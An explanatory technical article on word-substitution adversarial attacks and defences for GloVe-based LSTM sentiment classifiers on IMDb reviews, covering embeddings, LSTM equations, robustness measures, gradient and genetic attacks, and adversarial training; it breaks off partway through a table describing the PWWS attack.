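# Adversarial robustness of LSTM sentiment classifiers with GloVe embeddings on IMDb reviews

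## The reviews, the word vectors, the network and the attacker

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the opinion they express, and film reviews are its most familiar test case. In one long-standing design, a table of word vectors turns each word into a list of numbers, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes those lists in order and labels the text positive or negative. With GloVe vectors, which Stanford researchers published in 2014, such a classifier correctly labels about nine in ten reviews from the film site IMDb.

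A classifier's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its labels stay correct when someone alters the texts to make it fail. For sentiment classifiers, researchers have mostly studied the word substitution attack, which searches for word replacements that change the classifier's label but would not change a human reader's. The replacements can look trivial. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". A convolutional network, which scans a text through a short sliding window, classified the review as negative, but classified it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found". LSTMs are no more robust, and in the same paper an automatic search for such replacements left an LSTM with ordinary training correct on only 6.9% of 1,000 test reviews.

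### The reviews

Nearly all of this research uses the 50,000 labelled IMDb reviews that Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. They collected the reviews because the usual benchmark of the time held only 2,000 and had many correlations between its training and test texts. Their README, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, describes how they built the dataset. Half of the reviews are for training and half for testing, and positive and negative labels are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Negative reviews gave the film at most 4 stars out of 10 and positive ones at least 7, and the labelled set excludes those in between. It includes at most 30 reviews of any film, and no film appears in both halves, so a classifier cannot raise its test score by memorising character names.

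Leaving out reviews with 5 or 6 stars makes the task easier than classifying unfiltered reviews. It also helps research on attacks, because readers will seldom doubt the label of the original text, and any doubt about the altered text must then come from the alteration.

Review length also matters, because each word is a place where an attacker may try a change. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) report in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that the reviews average 229 words, but they cut them to 100 words for their experiments. Other researchers keep more of the text, which gives their attackers more places to make changes.

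### From words to vectors

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) first counts how often each word $j$ occurs within ten words of each word $i$ in a corpus of up to 42 billion words. A pair that stands $d$ words apart adds $1/d$ to the count $X_{ij}$. Dividing $X_{ij}$ by the total for word $i$ gives $P_{ij}$, the probability of finding $j$ near $i$.

Ratios of these probabilities carry meaning better than the probabilities do. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. "Water" goes with both words and "fashion" with neither, and their ratios are 1.36 and 0.96, close to one. So Pennington and colleagues looked for vectors whose differences reproduce the logarithms of such ratios. Give each word a vector $w_i$ and a second vector $\tilde w_k$ for its role as context. If $w_i \cdot \tilde w_k = \log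 P_{ik}$, then

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot \tilde w_k = \log \frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}},$$

as desired. Since $\log P_{ik} = \log X_{ik} - \log X_i$, where $X_i$ is the total for word $i$, a constant $b_i$ for each word can absorb the last term. A matching constant $\tilde b_k$ keeps the two roles symmetrical. Training then minimises the squared error over all pairs in a vocabulary of $V$ words:

$$J = \sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\,\bigl(w_i \cdot \tilde w_j + b_i + \tilde b_j - \log X_{ij}\bigr)^2 .$$

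The weight $f(x)$ equals $(x/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. Word pairs that never occur together therefore get zero weight, rare pairs get little, and very frequent pairs cannot dominate. Each word's published vector is the sum $w_i + \tilde w_i$, and sentiment classifiers usually use the 300-dimensional version.

The objective also explains a weakness of GloVe, which is that many antonyms have similar vectors. If two words have nearly the same counts with every context word, the error is smallest when their vectors have nearly the same product with every $\tilde w_k$, and that forces the vectors close together. Synonyms meet this condition, but so do pairs like "cheap" and "expensive", because people write both words about the same goods in the same kinds of sentence. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic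 Constraints* that the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and that the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west".

An attacker who drew replacements from plain GloVe neighbours would therefore often reverse the sense of a review, and a classifier that followed the reversal would be right to do so. Counter-fitting is the usual remedy. It takes finished vectors $v_i$ and moves them to new positions $v'_i$, guided by lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues measure distance as $d(u,v) = 1 - \cos(u,v)$, write $\tau(x)$ for $\max(0,x)$, and minimise the sum of three costs:

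$$\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{antonyms}} \tau\bigl(1 - d(v'_i, v'_j)\bigr)$$

$$\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{synonyms}} \tau\bigl(d(v'_i, v'_j)\bigr)$$

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \tau\bigl(d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

The antonym term is zero only when the two vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. The synonym term pulls pairs together until they point in the same direction. The last sum runs over $N(i)$, the words that were near word $i$ in the original space, and penalises any movement away from them to preserve the information from the corpus. With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, the procedure takes under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

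A word's neighbours in GloVe are not always synonyms. "Afford", for example, shares a topic with "expensive" but cannot replace it. On SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning, counter-fitting raised GloVe's rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. Individual human annotators average 0.78. Attackers who use counter-fitted neighbours therefore start with a better list of synonyms than GloVe offers, but the list is still noisy, and most attackers add further filters.

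The attacker and the classifier normally use different vectors. The classifier takes ordinary GloVe vectors as input, in which words with opposite meanings are close together, and has to learn from the labelled reviews which small differences between vectors matter for sentiment. The attacker uses the counter-fitted vectors only to decide which replacements are allowed.

### The network

An LSTM processes a review of $L$ words one position at a time. At position $t$ it combines the vector $x_t$ of the current word with two vectors left over from the previous position, the cell state $c_{t-1}$, which serves as memory, and the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which serves as output. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1997. In the form now in common use, the equations are

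$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{(new content)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
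\end{aligned}
$$

Training adjusts the weights in the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$, which are the same at every position. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An entry of $f_t$ near 1 therefore keeps the corresponding entry of the old memory almost unchanged, and an entry near 0 erases it. The input gate controls how much new content enters the memory, and the output gate controls how much of the memory passes into $h_t$. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, adds a second LSTM that reads from the last word to the first, and joins the two hidden states at each position.

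To turn the $L$ hidden states into one label, the classifier first computes a single vector $r$, usually either the last hidden state, $r = h_L$, or the average over all positions, $r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t$. One or two further layers convert $r$ into a single score, and the sign of the score gives the label.

The choice of read-out affects how a swapped word reaches the output. With the last-state read-out, a change in the memory at position $t$ is multiplied by every later forget gate, $f_{t+1} \odot \dots \odot f_L$. If those gates were all 0.95, less than 1% of the change would remain after a hundred words along this direct path. Changes also travel through $h_{t-1}$ into the gates, which makes the full effect hard to predict. With the average, every position contributes directly, but entries of $h_t$ lie between −1 and 1, so a change in the hidden state at one position shifts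 each entry of the average by less than $2/L$ by itself. The recurrence also carries the change to other positions, and an attacker can combine the effects of many swaps.

Classifiers in the work on attacks more often average the LSTM's states than use only the last one. Alzantot and colleagues averaged the outputs of an LSTM with 128 units. Jia and colleagues averaged the hidden states of a BiLSTM and used the last state only for an artificial task that required comparing the first word of a sequence with the last.

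### Accuracy on unaltered reviews

The LSTM of Alzantot and colleagues, which used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, labelled 90% of the test reviews correctly. They described this in 2018 as close to the best results on the dataset, but it was only a small improvement over simpler methods. Maas and colleagues had reached 88.89% in 2011 by combining learned word vectors with a record of which words a review contains. The word record alone, which ignores word order, gave 87.80%. Individual words, which are what a substitution attack changes, evidently carry much of the sentiment in a film review.

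Transformers have since overtaken LSTMs. They compute each word's representation from all the other words at once, and they are trained on large amounts of general text before being adapted to reviews. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), the transformer RoBERTa scored 93.02% on IMDb, its smaller relative DistilBERT 92.59% and a BiLSTM 85.15%. This gap needs careful interpretation because both kinds of model had handicaps. The BiLSTM had 64-dimensional word vectors, with no mention of GloVe, and made only four passes over the training data. It scored lower than even a linear classifier on weighted word counts, which reached 89.61%. The transformers received at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each review, little more than half of an average one.

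*Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*, a survey by Gosai, De and colleagues (2026), reports rough accuracy ranges of 90–93% for recurrent and attention-based networks, 94–97% for transformers and 97–98% for large language models. These ranges cover several "standard benchmarks" together, some of which consist of single sentences, so they don't measure accuracy on IMDb specifically. A GloVe LSTM at about 90% probably trails a well-tuned transformer by three to seven percentage points. It has long since stopped being the most accurate option, but it still matters in the literature because researchers have tried so many attacks and defences on it.

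### What the attacker may do

Jia and colleagues give the definition that makes exact statements about robustness possible. Let a review be a sequence of words $x = x_1, \dots, x_L$ with the correct label $y$. For each position $i$ there is a substitution set $S(x,i)$, the list of words that may stand there, which always includes the original word $x_i$. The attacker may choose any member of each set independently, so the set of all perturbed reviews is

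$$B(x) = \{\tilde x : \tilde x_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Its size is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets, $|S(x,1)| \times \dots \times |S(x,L)|$. For IMDb reviews, Jia and colleagues put the median at $10^{31}$ variants and the maximum at $10^{271}$. A review with 52 replaceable words and three substitutes for each has $4^{52}$ variants, about $2 \times 10^{31}$. At a million classifications per second, checking $10^{31}$ variants would take about $3 \times 10^{17}$ years, so both attackers and defenders have to work without checking every variant.

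The numbers depend on which words go into the sets. Jia and colleagues took the eight nearest neighbours of each word in the counter-fitted space, within a distance limit. They then removed every candidate that made the surrounding passage much less probable under a language model, a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. About half of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary have no neighbour within the limit, so the attacker cannot change them. They also deleted all words outside that vocabulary from the reviews, because a classifier could otherwise have gained robustness simply by relying on words that the attacker could not change.

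This recipe derives from an attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which had looser rules. Their attack was a genetic search that kept and recombined the most promising variants, and it looked up neighbours afresh after every swap. The same word could therefore change several times and drift from its original meaning, and the substitutions allowed at one position depended on earlier changes elsewhere. No fixed set $B(x)$ describes such an attack, which is a serious obstacle for a defender who wants to prove something about every permissible variant. This is why Jia and colleagues fixed the sets in advance from the original review.

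Many attacks also have a budget. If at most a share $\rho$ of the words may change, the attacker is confined to

$$B_\rho(x) = \{\tilde x \in B(x) : \tilde x_i \neq x_i \text{ at no more than } \rho L \text{ positions}\}.$$

Alzantot and colleagues set $\rho$ at 20%, while Jia and colleagues let every word change. A budget does more to keep the altered review readable than to shrink the search. If the review with 52 replaceable words is 100 words long and at most 20 words may change, roughly $5 \times 10^{23}$ variants remain.

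The attacker is also restricted in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each word vector. Gradients can only guide the choice of a replacement, because the attacker needs an actual word and most points between word vectors don't correspond to one. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Alzantot and colleagues assume that these outputs include confidence scores, so the attacker can tell whether a swap has brought the label closer to changing even when the label stays the same.

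### Five measures and their denominators

Researchers report attack results in several ways, and figures from different papers often can't be compared until the reader knows which reviews they count. In an invented example, a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test reviews correctly. An attack then changes the label of 600 of those, leaving 200 correct. Suppose someone also knew that only 185 reviews are safe against every permitted combination of substitutions, and that a proof exists for 170 of them.

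| Measure | Reviews that count | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | correct before any change | all tested reviews | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack, all reviews | still correct after the attack | all tested reviews | 20% |
| Accuracy under attack, initially correct reviews only | still correct after the attack | initially correct reviews | 25% |
| Attack success rate | label changed by the attack | initially correct reviews | 75% |
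| Robust accuracy | correct under every allowed combination | all tested reviews | 18.5% |
| Certified accuracy | proved correct under every allowed combination | all tested reviews | 17% |

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 600 of those 800. Accuracy under attack is then 20% if the 200 initially misclassified reviews are counted and 25% if they are excluded. Converting between the two figures requires the clean accuracy of the tested sample. Accuracy under attack over all reviews equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, here $0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only reviews that their model had classified correctly, to keep its ordinary errors from blurring the result, whereas Jia and colleagues drew 1,000 test reviews at random and counted the misclassified ones as failures.

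Robust accuracy is the quantity that a defender would like to know, and the size of $B(x)$ usually puts it out of reach. It can still be enclosed from two sides. If a proof covers every variant of a review, the review is robust. If a review is robust, no attack that stays within the substitution sets can succeed against it. Neither statement holds in reverse: a search may overlook the one combination that works, and a method of proof may be too coarse to confirm a review that is in fact safe. Counted over the same reviews, this gives

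$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy varies widely between models. Jia and colleagues trained one LSTM on reviews with random word substitutions. It classified 33.0% of the test reviews correctly under the genetic search attack, but they could certify 0.0% using interval bounds, so the true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between those figures. When they used the bounds in training, the two figures were 64.7% and 63.0%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points.

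The inequality holds only if certified accuracy and accuracy under attack refer to the same reviews, substitution sets and denominator. In the invented example, dividing the 170 proved reviews by the 800 initially correct ones gives a supposed lower limit of 21.25%, which is higher than the 20% accuracy under attack over all reviews. An attack that uses words outside the sets can also push accuracy below the certified figure without refuting any proof.

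## The first attacks, 2016–2018: from gradients to genetic search

The earliest attack on an LSTM sentiment classifier could replace any word in a review with any of 10,000 words, and aimed only to change the label with few replacements. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted it from attacks on image classifiers. Those attacks compute how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel, then shift the pixels accordingly.

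Two obstacles made it hard to do the same with text. An LSTM feeds its state at each position back into itself, so the chain rule does not apply directly. Words also can't change gradually, as a pixel's brightness can, and can only be replaced by other words. The first problem has an exact solution, but the second has only makeshift ones and causes most of the problems with gradient attacks on text.

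### How derivatives point to a replacement

The solution to the loop is unfolding. A review of $L$ words passes through the same LSTM $L$ times, so one can write the computation as $L$ copies of the network in a row, each of which receives one word and the states of the copy before it. The chain rule then works as in any other network. Let $x_i$ be the vector of the word at position $i$, $z_t = (c_t, h_t)$ the pair of states that the LSTM passes on after position $t$, and $s_y$ the score of the label $y$ that the classifier currently assigns. Papernot and colleagues averaged the hidden states into one vector $r$, so the derivative for word $i$ is

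$$J_i = \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{L}\,\frac{\partial s_y}{\partial r}\sum_{t=i}^{L}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i},
\qquad
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

$J_i$ has 128 entries, one for each coordinate of the word vector. Each entry measures how fast the current label's score would rise if that coordinate increased. A single backward pass through the unfolded network gives the derivatives for every position, using the same procedure that computes weight updates during training. The attack is white-box because it requires the network's weights. With only two labels, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other, so the attacker needs only the derivatives for the current label.

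For a small step $d$, replacing $x_i$ with $x_i + d$ changes the score by about $J_i \cdot d$. The attacker therefore wants every coordinate of $d$ to have the opposite sign to the matching entry of $J_i$. Almost certainly no word lies exactly where such a step ends, so the attack searches the dictionary $D$ for the word whose vector lies most nearly in the right direction:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_{z \in D}\,\bigl\|\operatorname{sgn}(x_i - z) - \operatorname{sgn}(J_i)\bigr\|.$$

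Here $\operatorname{sgn}$ replaces each entry with its sign. Only coordinates in which moving from $x_i$ to $z$ would raise the score add to the distance, each by the same fixed amount, so the rule picks the word with the fewest such coordinates. The attack makes that replacement, checks the label, and repeats at another position until the label changes.

This rule does not account for how far $z$ is from $x_i$, although the derivative describes only small steps, and it gives a coordinate with hardly any influence the same weight as a decisive one. It also does not require the replacement to keep the original word's meaning or even its part of speech. In the example Papernot and colleagues print, the classifier changed its label for "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" from negative to positive when "Excellent" replaced "I". Most readers would still take the review as negative,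 but they would notice at once that something is wrong with it. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work.

The attack changed the network's label for all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, or about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. But the network had memorised these reviews. Before the attack, it labelled all of them correctly, compared with only 78.21% of the 500 test reviews. It's hard to tell which way this biases the result, because a network tends to be very confident about texts it has memorised, but one that generalises so poorly may be easy to mislead. The word vectors had 128 dimensions, and the paper does not mention GloVe.

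A Stanford student project, *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks* by Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon, fills part of this gap. They ran a version of the attack on test reviews of up to 250 words. They describe their 50-dimensional vectors as Word2Vec but cite code by Adit Deshpande as the source. Deshpande (2017), in *Perform sentiment analysis with LSTMs, using TensorFlow*, identifies the 400,000 vectors he supplied as GloVe, which is a different method. Anderson and colleagues' network used the last-state read-out, so they changed up to 35 words nearest the end of each review.

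Accuracy fell from 82.24% to 39.86%. The second figure comes from a small subset, since the reported outcomes add up to 291 reviews, of which 116 were still classified correctly. If the network initially classified about 82% of that subset correctly, as it did in the full test, the attack caused it to misclassify roughly half of the reviews it had originally got right.

The text was even worse than in the original attack. "This excellent movie made me cry!" became "This excellent tsunga telsim grrr cry", probably because Anderson and colleagues chose the word with the largest projection onto the desired direction. This rule favoured words far from the original. The largest projections belong to words at the outer edge of the cloud of word vectors, and a vocabulary of 400,000 contains many rare names and fragments that might lie there. Papernot and colleagues had searched only 10,000 words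 that were frequent in reviews.

Anderson and colleagues also tried an attack that used no gradients. They used word counts from the training reviews to find the five words in each test review that most favoured the correct label, and replaced them with words that most favoured the other label. Accuracy fell to 59.36%. The strongest negative words included "uwe" and "boll", from a film director's name, and the strongest positive ones included "gunga" and "din", from a film title. These words express no opinion, so a classifier that responds to them has learned which films people liked as well as how people praise a film.

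### Choosing from a list of candidates

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, addressed the matching problem by first listing possible replacements for each word and then using derivatives only to choose among them. They attacked a convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 74.53% on IMDb, so their figures don't carry over to LSTMs, but the method is a step towards substitution sets.

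The attack first ranks the words of a review by their contribution to the current label. Deleting a word $w$ from the review $s$ measures its contribution directly, as the drop in the label's probability, $p(y \mid s) - p(y \mid s \setminus w)$. A long review would need many classifications, one per word, so Samanta and Mehta estimate the contributions from the gradient instead. The attack then works down the ranking until the label changes. It deletes adverbs with a high contribution. For any other word, it picks the candidate that contributes least to the current label and replaces the word with it, unless the word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, in which case it inserts the adverb before the adjective.

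The candidates include synonyms, as well as misspellings that happen to be real words, such as "god" for "good". The more inventive candidates depend on the film's genre. "Hilarious" is praise for a comedy and an insult to a horror film, but the classifier receives no information about the genre. Samanta and Mehta therefore include words that are typical of the review's label within the film's genre but typical of the opposite label across all films. In principle, these words change the classifier's label but not the label a reader who knows the genre would give. Accuracy under attack was 57.31% without these genre words and 32.55% with them.

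These figures probably understate how often the attack worked. The algorithm reverses whatever label the classifier assigns, so when it succeeds on a misclassified review, it makes the label correct. Samanta and Mehta report that with genre words it changed the label of 90.64% of the test reviews, which is hard to square with 32.55% accuracy in any other way. Let $a$ be the share of initially correct reviews whose label changed and $b$ the share of misclassified ones. Then

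$$0.7453\,a + 0.2547\,b = 0.9064, \qquad 0.7453\,(1-a) + 0.2547\,b = 0.3255,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.89$ and $b \approx 0.96$. On this reading, the attack success rate was 89%, and an attacker who left the misclassified reviews alone would have brought accuracy down to about 8%.

The classifier's changed predictions were not necessarily errors, because the attack could alter a review's meaning. In one published example, it changed "a real winner" to "a real whiner" and deleted "interesting" from the praise that followed. The altered reviews still averaged 0.92 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals.

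The difficulty of getting from a vector back to a word persisted in later white-box work. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the network as a system that an attacker steers, in the sense of control theory. They follow the network's state on the original review and on the altered one, and call the difference between the two $e$. At each position they change the word vector by

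$$\delta = \alpha B^{\top} e,$$

where the matrix $B$ describes how the state responds to the input and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The change adds $B\delta = \alpha B B^{\top} e$ to the difference. Since $e \cdot B B^{\top} e = \|B^{\top} e\|^2$ cannot be negative, this contribution never brings the two states closer together. The calculation needs only the current word and state, so the attacker can alter a text while it is still arriving, whereas Papernot and colleagues needed the whole review before they could compute anything.

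Deka and colleagues prove that some perturbations drive the two states steadily apart if the network's dynamics meet a certain condition. But they assume that the input vectors can take any value, and their proof concerns the distance between states, not the label. For film reviews, the attack again has to find a real word. Among the candidates $v$ on the same side as the perturbation $\delta$, meaning $(v - x)\cdot\delta \ge 0$, it takes the one nearest to the original vector $x$. This condition is weak, since $v - x$ can be almost at right angles to $\delta$. To keep the text readable, Deka and colleagues use a part-of-speech filter and the language model GPT-2, which receives the four preceding words, to limit the candidates to 20 words that fit the context.

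Deka and colleagues attacked an LSTM with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors and a test accuracy of 82.7%. For this model, they report two altered reviews but no success rate. In the first review, "really bad" became "really fantastic", and the classifier went from 99.99% confidence in the negative label to 97.88% in the positive one. A language model that predicts the next word does not prevent such replacements, because "fantastic" follows "this film is really" as naturally as "bad" does. Deka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the replacements do not make sense. They also point out that with a finite list of candidates, an attacker could try each one and check the classifier's output, without using derivatives. Two years earlier, Alzantot and colleagues had built an attack that worked this way.

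### The genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues presented their attack at EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, where the paper became one of the ten most cited. The attack is black-box, and its basic operation, Perturb, makes one replacement in a text:

1. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the number of neighbours that the word has within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted space. Common articles and prepositions are off limits.
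2. It looks up the eight nearest neighbours and discards any that are more than 0.5 away.
3. It puts each remaining neighbour into the text and keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model.
4. It submits these versions to the classifier and keeps the one with the highest probability for the target label, which is the wrong one.

A gradient attack first finds a direction in embedding space that would change the classifier's output, then looks for a word in that direction. Perturb starts with real words, keeps those that pass a test of meaning and a test of context, and only then considers their effect on the classifier. It therefore doesn't need to find a word to match a direction.

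One replacement is seldom enough, and the order and combination of replacements matter. Alzantot and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which keeps many versions of a text at once and makes new ones from the best. They begin with 60 copies of the review and apply Perturb once to each. The fitness $F_i$ of version $i$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label. If the classifier gives the fittest version the target label, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise the algorithm keeps that version unchanged and replaces the other 59 with new ones.

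For each new version, the algorithm draws two parents at random, choosing version $i$ with probability $F_i / \sum_j F_j$. At every position it takes the word from one parent or the other with equal probability (crossover). Then it applies Perturb to the new version (mutation). Suppose one parent has "horrific" for "terrible", the other has "youngsters" for "kids", and they are otherwise identical. On average, crossover gives a quarter of their children both changes, a quarter neither, and half only one. The process repeats for at most 20 generations.

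On average, the number of altered words a child inherits is the mean of its two parents' numbers, and mutation adds at most one more. Versions therefore gain roughly one altered word per generation, or somewhat more if heavily altered parents are also the fittest. After 20 generations, a version has about 20 altered words, which is also the limit that Alzantot and colleagues set for a 100-word review. If Perturb submits four versions each time, a full run takes about 5,000 to 6,000 classifications, a tiny fraction of the permitted combinations.

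### How often it succeeded

Alzantot and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 reviews drawn at random from those their LSTM had classified correctly. They counted an attack as a failure if it ran out of generations or needed to change more than 20% of the words.

| Attack | Success rate | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb applied repeatedly to one text | 52% | 19% |
| Genetic search | 97% | 14.7% |

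Accuracy under attack was thus 3% on the reviews the classifier had originally labeled correctly. With a clean accuracy of 90%, it would be about 2.7% on all test reviews.

Part of the genetic search's advantage over the simpler search must come from its ability to undo bad replacements. Perturb inserts its best candidate, and the published steps include no check that this candidate is better than the word already there. A search that works on a single text keeps every such replacement, useful or not, and each one counts towards the 20% limit. In the genetic search, a child can recover the original word from its other parent, which would also explain why this search changes fewer words.

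The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the simpler search needs only about 80 classifications (20 replacements with four candidates each), while a full genetic run needs several thousand. Perturb picks its positions at random, so running the simpler search 60 times on each review and keeping any success might have closed some of the gap, with about as many classifications as the genetic search. Alzantot and colleagues didn't report such a test, so their results don't show how much of the gap is due to crossover and how much to searching longer.

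The altered reviews are far more readable than those from the gradient attacks. In one, the reviewer complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8% confidence. "Horrific" is at least as negative as "terrible", and when 20 volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The classifier may have made the mistake because "terrible" is a standard word of complaint in reviews, while "horrific" is rarer and often describes what happens in a film.

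In another review, changing only "trite" to "petty" changed the label, but the classifier had started out just 50.53% confident that the review was negative. All four altered reviews in the paper end with between 51% and 64% confidence in the wrong label. This is expected because the search stops as soon as the label changes, so the results don't show how confident a mistake the attacker could have produced with more effort.

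Long texts are easier to attack because the attacker can replace more words. Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a classifier that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, and they could change only the second. These second sentences averaged nine words, so the limit of 25% of the words usually allowed two replacements. The genetic search succeeded on 70% of them, while the simpler search did not succeed on any.

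The attack did not depend on meaning drifting over repeated replacements, though drift may have helped. Jia and colleagues prevented drift by using fixed substitution sets, and the search still fooled a normally trained LSTM on most reviews. In their experiment, however, the search could change every word.

### A thousand altered reviews as a defence

Alzantot and colleagues also tried to defend the classifier. They attacked it on training reviews and collected 1,000 altered reviews that it misclassified. They then added these, with their correct labels, to the 25,000 originals and trained a new network from scratch. The new network classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, but they found no gain in robustness on the test set. They concluded that the attack produces very diverse alterations and that defending against it is difficult.

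The experiment supports the first conclusion to some extent. If the attack had relied on a few dozen weak spots, such as the network's response to "horrific", 1,000 examples would probably have covered most of them, and the success rate should have dropped. The network evidently memorised the added reviews without learning anything that carried over to new ones. Such a network memorises easily, as the perfect training accuracy of the LSTM that Papernot and colleagues attacked also shows.

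The retraining experiment is much weaker evidence about the difficulty of defence. The added reviews made up less than 4% of the new training set, and at least 24,000 of the original reviews had no altered version beside them. Each altered review was also only one of a vast number of possible variants. The paper gives no figures for the retrained network, and the attack's success rate could hide a modest improvement. When an attack succeeds 97% of the time without reaching its limit on changed words, a defence could force it to change 17% of the words instead of 14.7% and hardly affect the success rate.

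Samanta and Mehta had reported the opposite result a year earlier. After they retrained their convolutional network on altered versions of its training reviews, it classified 78.46% of the altered test reviews correctly, almost the same as the 78.00% for the originals. They altered reviews throughout the training set, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. But they appear to have tested the retrained network on reviews that they had altered to mislead the old one. An attacker who can query the retrained network would search for alterations that mislead it, so its accuracy on the old alterations is a poor guide to its accuracy against a new attack. Accuracy on the original test reviews also rose from 74.53% to 78.00%, so some of the improvement may come from further training.

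Alzantot and colleagues called their defence adversarial training, after a method that had worked for images. That method generates new adversarial examples against the current network at each training step. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) distinguishes it from data augmentation, which adds a fixed batch of altered texts to the training data. According to the paper's review of earlier work, augmentation sometimes helps against the attack that produced the added texts, but not against others. The 2018 experiment by Alzantot and colleagues used augmentation, and it didn't help even against the same attack.

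Later results suggest that the amount and choice of altered training text made the difference. Training with random substitutions, without searching for harmful ones, raised the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' LSTM under the genetic search from 6.9% to 33.0%. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) reports that a later defence, which models the substitutions as changes to the word vectors, left an LSTM with 76.7% accuracy under a genetic attack that omitted the language-model filter.

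In 2018 the attack was too slow to make full adversarial training practical. A successful attack on one review took an average of 43.5 seconds on a graphics processor, so generating 1,000 altered reviews took about 12 hours. Generating one for each of the 25,000 training reviews would have taken more than 12 days, and full adversarial training would have required a new set on every pass through the data.

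## Faster attacks from 2019 and how far accuracy falls

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues chooses which words to change largely at random, and it can need thousands of classifications to attack a difficult review. Attacks from 2019 and 2020 save effort in different ways. Some first measure which words matter, one uses much larger substitution sets, and others don't need confidence scores. Several reduce the accuracy of an LSTM with GloVe vectors on IMDb to below 1% while changing only about 3 to 5% of the words.

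### Ranking the words first

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presented an attack that later papers call PWWS. The attack takes replacement words from WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. It can also replace the name of a person, place or organisation with another name of the same type, taken from texts with a different label.

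PWWS is a black-box attack that needs the classifier's probabilities. For a review $x$ with the correct label $y$, it works as follows:

1. For each word $w_i$, it tries every synonym and keeps the one that lowers $P(y \mid x)$ the most. Call this drop $\Delta P_i$.
2. It puts a marker for an unknown word in place of $w_i$ and records how far $P(y \mid x)$ falls. This second drop is the word's saliency, $S_i$.
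3. It gives each word the score
$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\,\Delta P_i .$$
4. It replaces words in descending order of $H_i$ until the label changes.

Take three words A, B and C from an invented review:

| Word | Saliency $S_i$ | Weight | Drop $\Delta P_i$ | Score $H_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.385 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.315 | 0.20 | 0.063 |
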